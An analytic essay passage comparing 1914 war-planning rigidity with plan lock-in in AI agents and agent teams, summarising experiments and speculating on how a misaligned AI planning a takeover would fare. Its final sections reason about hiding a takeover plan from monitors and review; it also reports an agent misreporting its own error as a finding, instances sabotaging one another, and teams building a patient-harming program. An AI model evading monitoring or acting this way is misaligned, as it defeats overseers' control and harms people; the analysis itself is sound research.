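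This implies more patience in a fast-changing world, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's fast world rewarded agents that reconsidered often. The results differ because Tewari's two-period case assumes that a new shock spoils a freshly revised plan as thoroughly as an old one, so revising early gains little. In Tileworld, change also creates new holes, and an agent that reconsiders often can pursue them. The week before the war contained both kinds of change. Russia's general mobilization ruined existing plans, while Lichnowsky's telegram seemed to offer an opportunity.

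Repairs can also pile up. Tewari assumes that each one makes the plan slightly harder to run, a burden he calls patch debt. If this burden grows larger than the extra burden of making a new plan, the planner eventually rebuilds. Otherwise it can keep patching indefinitely. Straub's much-amended railway plan may have become worth replacing before 1914, but we can't tell from the model because nobody recorded either burden.

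Assessing the damage also takes time, and is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. Suppose the damage is equally likely to be light, making repair better by 4 units, or heavy, making replanning better by 6. A planner who has to guess should replan. Checking first lets the planner repair when the damage is light, which is 4 units better than replanning. This happens half the time, so checking is worth up to 2 units on average.

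### A general staff in July 1914

By the last week of July, no staff had time to replan a whole deployment. Moltke told Wilhelm that his arrangements had taken a year, and he had only a few hours to change them. This resembles a more extreme version of the example in which replanning costs 10, so the staff had good reason to keep its plan whatever the stability price. Railwaymen, corps commanders and allies also relied on the plan, which was another reason to keep it. Even a general who didn't favor the offensive or want to exclude politicians could have told Wilhelm that the whole army couldn't be sent east that night.

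The model offers much less justification for staffs that refused repairs. When Wilhelm halted the division at Trier, he changed one early movement and left the rest of the deployment alone. Austria-Hungary's Second Army is a harder case, because redirecting it meant new orders for twelve divisions. But the lines to Galicia were still free, so the two movements were more like separate chains than one long one. When Straub warned of a catastrophe, he treated damage to part of the plan as damage to nearly all of it.

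How hard it was to replan in a crisis also depended on work done in peacetime. Suppose that keeping a spare deployment plan up to date took 1 unit of resources a year, and that having it in a crisis would save 50. It would be worth keeping if the chance of needing it were above 2 per cent a year. Moltke thought a war with Russia alone very unlikely, so he could have defended dropping the eastern plan in April 1913 on these grounds. But the staff maintained the plan, and the government would have benefited from it. An office that considers only its own workload will keep too few spare plans, even if it has no wish to limit the government's choices.

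Tewari's model assumes a single decision-maker who has one fixed goal and knows how difficult replanning would be. Wilhelm had to take Moltke's word for the difficulty, and he also wanted a different war. The model cannot represent that change of goal because it only compares ways of reaching the same one.

The model's biggest omission is an opponent who reacts, and Tewari acknowledges that it covers only a single planner. It could include a fixed penalty for delay. If a fresh plan took five days longer than a patch and the penalty was 2 units a day, replanning would add 10 units. That would be enough for a traveller racing an approaching storm, but in 1914 the harm from a day's delay depended on how the other side used the day. If Germany had paused, Russia might have paused as well, or it might have brought up more troops. Each government had to guess what the other would do, and its own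 precautions affected the other's guess.

An opponent also chooses which parts of a plan to damage. Tirpitz kept his plan for a battle near Heligoland while the British moved their blockade out of his reach. A planner who expects this has reason to revise early, before the opponent adapts, and to hide how far the plan can change.

Commitment can be useful against an opponent, a benefit that models of a single planner leave out. Bratman discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, really intends to drink a mild poison the next afternoon. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is no reason to drink. Anyone who foresees this will struggle to form the intention. The philosopher Edward McClennen concludes that people do better if they are the kind who would go through with it. Bratman thinks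 this is wrong for people who can see that drinking would be pointless, but he accepts that a designer might build such firmness into a machine if it gave better results overall.

Deterrence works in a similar way. A government gains if its rivals believe it will mobilize without stopping to reconsider, because that may keep them from starting a crisis. If a crisis begins anyway, that gain is gone and the government would do better to reconsider. A general staff could therefore have had a reason to want an unstoppable plan in 1912 but not on 1 August 1914. However, a plan can deter only rivals who know about it, and Germany kept the attack on Liège secret.

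## Whether a single AI agent gets stuck in its plan

Experiments since 2025 show AI agents persisting with failed plans, even though an agent that can write a new plan in seconds usually has little reason to keep a bad one. Often the agent lacked the ability to notice the failure or to find another way to reach its goal. Keeping a failed plan counts as lock-in only if the agent could have switched and would have done so had it assessed the situation afresh.

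### Where an agent keeps its plan

A language model carries nothing over from one step to the next unless the scaffold supplies it again. At each step the scaffold sends the model a text, called its *context*, which normally contains the task, the model's earlier actions and their results. Suppose an agent is organizing a workshop for forty people. It books a hall on Monday, and on Wednesday a burst pipe floods the building.

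The context still contains Monday's confirmation, and the model rereads it at every step. Nothing in the confirmation shows that it is out of date. When the context grows too long, the scaffold may replace it with a summary, which could shorten "hall confirmed, subject to a plumbing inspection" to "hall booked".

Many scaffolds also keep a written task list so the agent doesn't lose its place in a long job. The agent ticked off "find a venue" on Monday and has moved on to the catering and the signs, which both depend on the hall's address. It will return to the venue only if something prompts it to reopen a finished item.

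Stored memory can outlast the job itself. The newsletter issue *Hermes vs. OpenClaw, Cybersecurity Alarms Ring, More-Interactive Conversations* describes Hermes Agent, an agent program that writes its own instruction files, or skills. It writes one when it has worked on a problem for a long time or fixed an error, and judges that it has succeeded. A background program archives any skill that has gone unused for more than 90 days, but a skill for booking the flooded hall would remain for as long as the agent kept using it.

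The people who run an agent also decide which tools it may use. If they have authorized payments to only one hall, the agent can learn of the flood and find a better venue but still be unable to book it. Permissions can stop an agent from carrying out a plan it has already revised, whereas old notes only make it less likely to revise the plan.

Most scaffolds contain retry rules, ordinary code that repeats a failed action a few times, often before the model receives any error. Retrying works well when a booking site is busy but wastes time if the hall being booked has closed. A rule with no limit could keep the agent waiting indefinitely.

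### Finding another route

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could find a backup when a tool failed. They wrote 830 questions about databases, along with 4,450 functions, which are small programs that each look up one sort of fact. Every question had at least two solutions that used different functions. The agent had to search for suitable functions and write code to call them. In one of the two conditions compared, the researchers disabled the first function the agent tried and told it, in an error message, to try a different one.

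Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71.4 per cent of the questions correctly when everything worked and 41.1 per cent when its first choice failed. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5 to 38.4 per cent, and three open-weight models lost a similar share of theirs. These models are now well out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest, but Wang and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause, which is more useful here.

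In more than half of the failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. These failures show a lack of ability, since an agent can't switch to a function it hasn't found. In another 12 to 26 per cent, depending on the model, the right function appeared but the agent never used it. For Gemini this was about 125 questions out of 830. Some of these agents may have been locked in, but others may have failed to recognize the function as useful. Gemini also got 29 per cent of the questions wrong when no function was disabled, so the disabled function can't explain all of its failures.

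Another version of the test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers gave the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 only the three functions it needed, so that it didn't have to search for them, the failure of one had little effect on its performance. Qwen did much worse when they added 78 irrelevant functions. If it tended to stick to its first plan, it should have struggled with three functions too.

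Wang and colleagues also removed every correct function, which made the questions unanswerable. Llama 3.3 often stopped early, while Qwen 2.5 tended to continue until it ran out of turns. But an agent that keeps trying different functions isn't necessarily stuck in its plan. It may only be bad at detecting when a goal is out of reach.

The scaffold can also determine how much of an old plan survives. Yuan and colleagues compared repairing disrupted travel plans with replanning them. When several bookings failed at once and Gemini 3.8 Flash edited the old itinerary directly, it fixed 67 per cent of the trips and kept 86 per cent of the original arrangements in those it fixed. When the same model instead passed the traveller's requirements to a program that planned the whole trip again, the success rate was 93 per cent, but only 57 per cent of the arrangements survived. The gap in success rates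 was widest when a flight, a hotel and an attraction all fell through. Editing then fixed 19 trips out of 50, and replanning fixed 46.

The comparison does not test the model alone, because the other program did the replanning and the editing method allowed only a few rounds of correction. The researchers also told both systems exactly which bookings had failed, so neither had to detect a problem. But the comparison shows that an agent may keep a plan because its designers gave it a tool for patching and none for starting again.

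### Faults that give no warning

An agent usually has to discover for itself that its plan has stopped working. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, such as weather services and flight-booking systems. They ran each task once without a fault and once with each of four types of fault. The faulty tool returned either an error message or false data in the correct format, such as a negative number of items in stock, and the fault either occurred once or persisted. If it occurred once, a retry would work. If it persisted, the agent had to use another tool or, if there was none, stop and report the problem.

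The researchers repeated the faulty runs with a prompt that warned that tools might fail or return bad data and suggested what to do if they did. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly, first without the warning and then with it.

| Model | No fault | Lasting error message | False data once | False data every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.5 | 16.5 → 18.3 | 6.3 → 7.5 | 4.5 → 5.0 |
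| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 27.0 → 39.5 | 5.8 → 27.8 | 6.0 → 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 30.0 → 42.5 | 6.8 → 43.3 | 9.0 → 34.0 |

Without a warning, all three models almost always failed when a tool returned false data, even though calling the same tool again would have solved the problem in the third column. The warning hardly helped Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small model, but it raised Gemini's success rate more than sixfold.

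This is the best evidence of lock-in in any of these experiments. The warning gave Gemini no new tool and did not identify the faulty one. Gemini often recovered once it had a reason to check, so it must already have been able to. Before the warning, it had treated the data as correct without checking, which is one way a decision-maker can be locked in. Qwen more likely lacked the ability to recover, because it failed about as often after the warning as before.

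Another difference between the prompts might explain part of the gain. The ordinary prompt told the agent to complete every part of the task and did not mention stopping, while the warning explained when to stop. This could have helped in the tasks where a lasting fault left no alternative, at most a quarter of the total. It can't account for the gain in the third column, where the agent only had to try again.

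Even when an error message alerted them to the fault, the nine models recovered from only 38 per cent of lasting faults, compared with 81 per cent of temporary ones. They did best when the failed tool had a simple substitute. They did worse in tasks with several branches and about eleven steps, where the agent, like a staff officer rerouting a train in 1914, had to work out which other steps a substitute would affect.

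### A clean record of an uncorrected mistake

An agent can get false information from its own history as well as from its tools. Scaffolds often edit that history when they shorten it, repair it after an error or hand a task to another agent. A designer might reasonably want to remove mistakes so that they don't mislead the model. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a mistake is removed from the history but remains in the world.

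In their first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a plan of meals and venues for a week. The researchers stopped 319 of these tasks about two-thirds of the way through, after an agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, with the same grid but one of four versions of the history. The researchers measured what share of the next few unfinished squares the new model got right, counting the square with the wrong value as unfinished.

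With the original history, the models got 50 per cent of the squares right, and adding an irrelevant note made no clear difference. When the note identified the mistake and gave the correct value, the score rose to 66 per cent. But when the researchers rewrote the history so that the earlier agent seemed to have entered the correct value, the score fell to 44 per cent. The rewritten history contained the correct value, so a model that merely copied what it read would have scored higher than with the original history.

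The models may have treated the square as finished and left it alone, as our workshop organizer would with a ticked item. That can't explain the nearly two-thirds of the loss that fell on other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for it. Their 24-step limit also cut off many runs, so some models may have run out of steps before they could correct the grid.

In a follow-up, a note that pointed out the wrong entry but gave no replacement had no clear effect. A note with only the correct value raised the score by about 12 points. This suggests that the models mainly had trouble finding the right value, not recognizing that the old one was wrong.

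The second experiment used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The researchers paused an agent just after it had changed a database, for example by sending an email. They kept or removed the change, and separately set the history to show success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 finished the tasks, across 1,040 runs.

| | Change missing from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
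| History reports success | 28% of tasks completed | 49% |
| History reports failure | 45% | 38% |

A false report of success lowered the completion rate by 17 points. A false report of failure also did harm, partly because the models repeated work. When the original action had added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51 per cent of runs with a false failure report, compared with 4 per cent when the history correctly reported success. The failure report also stated that no data had changed, while the success report was usually a routine confirmation, so the failure report may have been more forceful as well as false.

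When the history reported success but the change was missing, the models repeated the action in 53 per cent of the runs, compared with 10 per cent when the change was present. So in many runs, the models detected that the history was wrong and acted accordingly.

In the other runs, the agent lacked information, roughly as Bethmann did before he learned about Liège. This resembles organizational rigidity, with the scaffold in place of the general staff. Unlike Bethmann, who depended on his officers for the information, an agent in AppWorld could have checked the database itself.

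An agent's history can disagree with the actual state of the world even without tampering. In the runs from which the researchers took their grids, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished. In 393 of these, the grid contained a wrong value that the agent's history showed as successfully entered. In AppWorld, the researchers checked 72 changes recorded as successful, and all of them had happened.

### Whether stronger models do better

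Newer models complete far more tasks, but their ability to recover from faults seems to have improved more slowly. Among the six open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an 18-point increase in success on tasks without faults but only a 5-point increase in recovery from faults. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, and size is a crude measure of capability. In 2025, Wang and colleagues similarly found that larger models answered more questions but were no more resilient.

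False histories can mislead newer models too. Pakhomov and colleagues ran the AppWorld test on eight models. In at least six, the effect of a success report clearly depended on whether the change had really happened. The effect differed by 62 points between the two cases for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much older GPT-4o.

None of these experiments included the strongest current models, and the evidence on those is more mixed. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reported in July that Claude Fable 5 led one of its tests while averaging 6.5 turns per task. Grok 4.5 averaged 17.4 turns and at times got stuck in loops, so the leading model didn't succeed simply by persisting longer.

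GPT-6 Astra has done even better at adapting to new surroundings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, and beat a human standard for efficient play on 96 per cent of the levels. An agent that kept acting on a wrong idea of the rules would waste moves and miss that standard. MindStudio, which sells agent-building software, points out that the launch chart compared this result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. Astra apparently had an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. If so, some of the gain came from the adapter, but the model and adapter together still adapted very well.

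AI agents look worse on research tasks, perhaps because nothing in them reveals a mistake as quickly as losing a game does. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave leading models samples of its own work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Astra could have checked the limit it had set, but it apparently never considered that its own design might be the cause.

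A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Falling short of that standard doesn't by itself show lock-in. A model that handed in a weak first draft would be locked in if it could recognize a better one but never tried to write it. If it would choose the weak draft over a better one, its problem would be poor judgement.

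A model may also try many ideas without finding a good one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents spent thousands of dollars of computing time on experiments, but the best achieved only 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. They had the resources to drop a weak idea, but apparently couldn't find a much better one.

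Lack of ability explains most of the recorded failures better than lock-in does. Lock-in probably explains part of the rest, especially where a general warning was enough to make a capable model check its data. If that pattern holds, better models will more often have an alternative available, and a larger share of their remaining failures will come from not looking for one. A few words in a prompt can partly correct this failure to look.

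Researchers could test for lock-in more directly with the method Pakhomov and colleagues used. They could pause an agent in the middle of a task and give a fresh copy of the same model the current facts without the old plan. If the fresh copy usually chose a different course and the original kept to the old plan, the original would be locked in. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

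We also learn little from them about how an agent would act against an opponent. If an update closed a security flaw that a misaligned system was trying to exploit, its next attempt would return an error and it would probably notice. It might continue for longer if its developers made the flaw look open and fed it false results. But a system planning a takeover would have good reason to expect this, so the results with a warning are probably the better guide. Even with a warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 66 per cent of the tasks in which a tool kept returning false data, and those tasks were only about five to fifteen steps long.

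## Whether dividing work among AI instances recreates a bureaucracy

A single agent that acts on an outdated fact can often correct itself by checking, as the tests with faulty tools showed. In a team, the correct fact may be in another instance's context, and the instance that needs it may have no indication that it exists. The German government had this problem in July 1914, when its general staff knew about the plan to attack Liège and its chancellor did not. Instances that seldom get stuck alone might therefore still get stuck as a team.

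### How a team splits a job

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a common arrangement in the documentation for its coding tool. One instance leads the others, assigning tasks and combining the results. The others work independently, each in its own context, and can message one another.

Dividing the work has benefits besides speed. At Cursor, a company that sells coding software, *planner* instances split up a goal and *worker* instances carry out the pieces. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, argues that this mainly helps with memory. A planner that never writes code has room in its context for the whole project, and a worker can use its entire context for one small piece.

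Suppose a lead divides the planning of the workshop for forty people among three workers. The first books a hall, subject to a plumbing inspection, but reports only "hall booked". The lead passes the address to the second, which picks a menu to suit the hall's kitchen, and to the third, which orders the signs. Neither has seen the booking, so both treat a provisional arrangement as final. If a pipe then bursts, the hall's email may go unread because the first worker has finished and stopped running.

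Dividing the work raises what Tewari calls the stability price. One instance could change the hall, the menu and the signs together, but a team has to tell every worker that relied on the old address, and any worker that misses the message will keep using that address.

### What a successor has to rediscover

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured what one instance loses when it takes over from another. They had the open-weight model Qwen start 75 programming tasks and interrupted it at 181 points, such as just after its first edit or its first test result. A successor then continued from the same files, with either no account of the earlier work, the full log, a written summary or structured notes. Three models served as successors, in 2,172 runs. The table shows results for two of these models, counting each action and each tool result as one event.

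| What the successor received | Qwen: median events | Qwen: tasks solved | Devstral: median events | Devstral: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 46.4% | 175 | 34.3% |
| Files and full log | 41 | 52.5% | 73 | 49.2% |
| Files and summary | 53 | 51.4% | 123 | 43.6% |
| Files and structured notes | 55 | 50.8% | 125 | 44.8% |

The files contained the earlier agent's changes but not its reasons or failed attempts, so the successor had to work these out again. A summary saved Qwen most of that effort but saved Devstral much less. The full log helped most, but it was about nine times as long as the notes, with a median first prompt of 87,000 characters. A lead that read a prompt that long from each of a thousand workers would have to read 87 million characters.

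These were small models, and a stronger one might reconstruct the history faster. The missing history also added work more reliably than it reduced success, since the notes had no clear effect on how many tasks Qwen solved. This is at most a weak form of lock-in. It would matter more in a crisis, when a successor might not have time to find out why its predecessor had rejected the obvious alternative.

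### Facts that someone in the team already had

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several people with a team in which each person had a separate agent. In one test, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and an agent had to move a routine appointment to make room for each. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents succeeded in about 70 per cent of cases and a single agent in 85 per cent.

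Missing information explains only part of the difference. For 80 per cent of the patients the team failed, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end. For 57 per cent, the agent handling the patient had them all when it last acted. That agent often booked a later day instead of displacing another patient. Under new instructions, the agents had to insist on a same-day visit, use what other callers told them and book before ending the call. The team's success rate across all the clinic tests rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's original 84.3.

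Agents can also read messages too late. In another test, a group shared a food order or a booking, and one member had a particular request. Across four models, the agent that completed the order had been sent the request in at least 94 per cent of runs, but had it in its context in only 47 to 67 per cent. The rest of the time the message was still unread. Paliskara and colleagues reran the orders that Opus 5 teams had got wrong. The teams honoured the request in 45.5 per cent of plain reruns, and letting only a lead complete the order did about as well. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73.1 per cent. Wilhelm's "Halt in Belgrade" had a similar problem, because Austria-Hungary declared war on the day he thought of it.

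These agents worked for people with competing wishes, whereas the instances of a misaligned system might all have the same goal. But a common goal does not solve the problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four copies of a model chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, and each copy also had facts of its own that favoured the better one. A single instance with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 were right in about 85 per cent of cases, and groups of the other models in 17 to 36 per cent.

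### Checks that nobody made

People in a group often leave a problem for someone else to deal with, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in teams of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The manager split a programming job into eight parts, and the coders could not message one another.

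In one job, the team had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the team had to decide which goal to give up. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of Claude Mythos Preview instances wrote the program than when one instance wrote it alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 points for the older Opus 4.1. In a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's general ability was therefore a poor guide to how its teams would behave.

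Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. The sepsis gap averaged 24 points across the models and shrank to about 4 after the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. This is a correlation, and it was much weaker in the news job, where it held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

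Each coder had some excuse for keeping to its own part, because an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can do damage. Neither a group chat nor having the agents review one another's work reliably helped, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The best remedy combined a written statement of the safety goals with a safety lead, a coder responsible for the finished program that could change any file. In Germany in 1914, nobody below the Kaiser had comparable authority over the army, the navy and the chancellor.

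Cursor's *Self-driving codebases* reports that when the company first let agents work together without assigned roles, the agents avoided conflict by making small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the project as a whole.

The sepsis experiment comes close to the test for lock-in that the single-agent studies lacked, because it compares a team's choice with what the same model chooses alone. But the team had no old plan to keep. Missing more cases also saved money, which was the team's other goal, so the team wasn't incompetent. A team with one overriding goal might check its work more carefully. The experiment does show how a broken plan could survive in a team if every worker's part passes its own test and nobody tests the whole plan.

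### Two copies and a failing investment

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, people acted as executives who split research money between two divisions of a company. They were most likely to favour a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini versions of this task in 6,500 trials, reported in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*.

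In the first study, the model worked alone. One of two divisions received $10 million. After learning how that division had performed over five years, the model split another $20 million between the two. The table shows the average amount that went to the division funded first.

| Who chose the division | It did badly | It did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

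The model limited its funding of failed divisions, and it gave slightly less when it had chosen the division itself than when a predecessor had. In the 500 trials where its own choice had failed, it never gave that division more than $8 million.

In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. In 500 trials, it never supported a proposal to put more into a failing division. That result is less impressive because the model also supported only 5.6 per cent of proposals to put more into a successful one.

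In the third study, two instances exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment before deciding. When they were peers who had to decide jointly, they escalated in 249 of 251 trials, or 99.2 per cent. When one was the vice-president and the other only advised, they escalated in 115 of 249, or 46.2 per cent. Consulting another copy seems to have made the decision worse, and much worse when the two had to agree.

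The size of the effect is uncertain. The first study measured dollars and the third counted decisions, so their results can't be compared exactly. The averages that Barkett and colleagues list for the two kinds of pair also can't be right, because they would imply that 73 per cent of the money went to the consumer division overall, while the paper puts that figure at 49 per cent. Instances working alone didn't go through three rounds of deliberation, so the escalation may have come from longer discussion rather than from the presence of a second party.

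In the fourth study, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. His stock options depended on the division, his job was at risk, and he was going through a divorce and paying for a child's university education. Asked to divide $50 million, the model gave the division 68.95 per cent on average, and at least 60 per cent in nearly every trial. The study had no comparison group without these pressures. The model may also have been portraying what such a man would do, which is a reasonable response to a request to play him.

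All four studies used the same model, from April 2025, and its choices had no real consequences. The studies are best read as a warning that a model that shows good judgement alone may not do so when its role changes or it works with others. Instructions for a worker in an AI team would not include a divorce, but leads routinely give workers roles, and some of those roles could include defending a particular piece of work.

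### What large teams have achieved

Despite these problems, some very large teams have worked well. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how one lead and 999 helpers wrote a formal proof, one in which a computer checks every step, of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The team finished in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's first formal proof of the theorem, in September 2026, had taken dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days, and the proof itself was seven times as long.

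Early attempts at the September proof failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. A platform that showed which statements still needed proofs solved this. The November team had only general tools, including a shared database where agents claimed tasks, exchanged notes and recorded finished work. A worker could look up what others had done without waiting for the lead to summarize it.

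Mathematics suits this kind of team unusually well. Workers don't have to trust one another, because the computer rejects a false proof whoever wrote it. A theorem also stays proved, while practical arrangements can fail after they are made, as when a booked hall floods. People had already done part of the planning, so the team started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 proved lemmas. The result shows that a thousand instances can coordinate on a huge task, but it is little evidence of how they would revise a plan when the world changed.

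Cursor's experience is evidence that better organization can remove some of the failures. It tested two versions of its system by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from the documentation alone. Both used the same model, Grok 4.5. Cursor paused the old version within two hours, after it had produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits. Planners that were unaware of one another had duplicated work, and the project ended up with three separate packages for the database language SQL. The redesigned version had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. Lin works for the company that sells the system, but the difference is too large for favourable reporting alone to explain.

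### A staff without careers

Some of the rigidity of 1914 came from motives that instances of a model don't obviously have, such as French officers' concern for their careers and Waldersee's wish to keep politicians out of the war plan. An instance has no promotion to lose if the lead discards its work, and no regiment or service to defend, so it has little reason to hide an alternative plan if the lead asks for one.

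However, contradictory orders can create rivalry even among instances that have no careers to protect. Anthropic told three instances of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of these conflicts ended in a truce, but with two older models most ended by force or never ended. A lead instance that changed its plan and told only half its workers could start the same kind of fight.

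Instances can also develop procedures that nobody asked for. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes fifty copies of GPT-6.1 Sol that spent three hours in Minecraft after being told to build a thriving civilization. The first agent in the directory became the leader, and others asked for her approval. The agents appointed officials, issued permits, kept a ledger of rations and sent about 5,900 messages, while living in crowded shelters with little food. Y Combinator did not compare them with a single planner, so the paperwork may have been a sensible response to the shortage.

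Copies of an AI tend to make the same mistakes, more so than members of an army staff do. Anthropic found that when thirty instances started work on a game at the same moment, eighteen gave their version of the code the same name. Shared mistakes undermine review. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain flaw 20 per cent of the time. Three reviewers who err independently will all miss it 0.8 per cent of the time, but three copies that always err together will all miss it 20 per cent of the time.

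Shared errors can keep a whole group acting on outdated information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), copies of a model chose between two services, and an old report listed the first as having no capacity. In one version of the test, none of the copies of Claude Haiku tried it. When the experimenters sent one agent there and its success appeared in the shared record, all the remaining copies switched at once and left the second service idle. They would have completed more jobs by splitting up between the two services.

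Kennedy learned the weaknesses of SIOP-62 from Kaysen, who had no part in writing it. A lead instance could similarly ask a fresh instance to criticize its plan. The fresh instance would still have the model's blind spots, even without the lead's context. A different model might be a better critic, though a misaligned system would have to trust that model to keep its plan secret.

Secrecy would also make the best remedies harder to use. The safety document and the shared database both worked because every instance could read them, but people can read them too. In the Fermat experiment, one program checked each command and file edit before it ran, and another later reviewed everything the team did. A misaligned system preparing a takeover under such monitoring could hardly write its plan in the database. It could tell each instance only the part of the plan that instance needed to know, but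 then an instance might not recognize news that had ruined the whole plan. Germany's secrecy about Liège had left Bethmann in much the same position.

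## What a unified planner could and could not keep flexible

A team of instances can stay locked into a plan because one of them knows something that another needs to know. A *unified planner*, a single decision-maker that holds the whole plan and can revise any part of it, would avoid that problem. Several writers expect advanced AI systems to come close to this. If they are right, a misaligned AI might avoid much of what locked the governments of 1914 into their plans, but it would still face physical delays and opponents who react.

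### The case for a planner that never gets stuck

Part of the case rests on speed. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. That figure exaggerates the advantage, because a single thought takes many switches. But even a planner two thousand times faster than Moltke's staff could have redone the staff's year of work in under five hours.

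The fullest picture of such a planner comes from an essay about business, *What fully automated firms will look like*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It describes a hypothetical Google run by copies of one AI modelled on its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, and none has a private interest to protect. The central AI learns from everything they see, so it does not depend on filtered reports, and every product follows "a single coherent vision". With five minutes of computing time to spare, the central AI compares 1,000 alternative strategies, whereas the German army had only one by July 1914.

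Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers programs that imitate human brains closely enough to do almost any job. He argues that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could coordinate unusually well, which might help solve global problems but might also help them override human values.

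Easy replanning would reduce technical rigidity, and shared goals and memory would reduce organizational rigidity. Neither would remove the strategic pressure that comes from having opponents. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines a "singleton" as an agent that is internally coordinated and has no opponents. Patel and Shulman mainly give reasons to expect the coordination, and a system that has not yet taken over still has opponents.

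### Why shared goals may not be enough

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepts that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but argues that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". The team experiments support him, since copies of one model with a common goal still failed to pool what they knew.

Hanson also doubts that the copies' goals would stay the same. He thinks Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that every copy can easily store. But values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, and copies that adapt to different work may come to want different things. Finding and correcting these differences could take a lot of resources. Hanson notes that in species and human organizations, small groups often agree closely on values, while large groups agree much less.

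Shulman's remedy is to delete each copy after a short period of work and replace it with a fresh copy of the same saved state. Hanson objects that this would slow innovation, because the skills of copies that have adapted to different tasks may be hard to merge. Replacing copies this way could also keep an old plan in place, because each fresh copy would start without its predecessor's discoveries.

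Patel expects future systems to solve this by merging. The central AI would reabsorb what its copies had learned, and models would exchange their internal representations directly instead of writing messages, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Today's teams are far from this, and Patel is only 25 per cent sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work. He also warns that a firm's internal planning has to be checked against something outside it, such as profit and loss, or it may drift away from reality. A system planning a takeover would have no such record of earlier results to learn from. All 1,000 of its strategies could share one mistake, such as assuming that people would take a week to respond when they would take a day.

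Unity inside the firm could also make the firm harder for outsiders to check. Patel expects the AI managers to know everything and the shareholders to know almost nothing. Wilhelm was in a similar position to those shareholders when Moltke told him that the army could not go east. If a government relied on one AI for its war plans, and the AI reported that an alternative was technically impossible, the government might have no second staff to check that claim.

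### Steps that take time however fast the planner thinks

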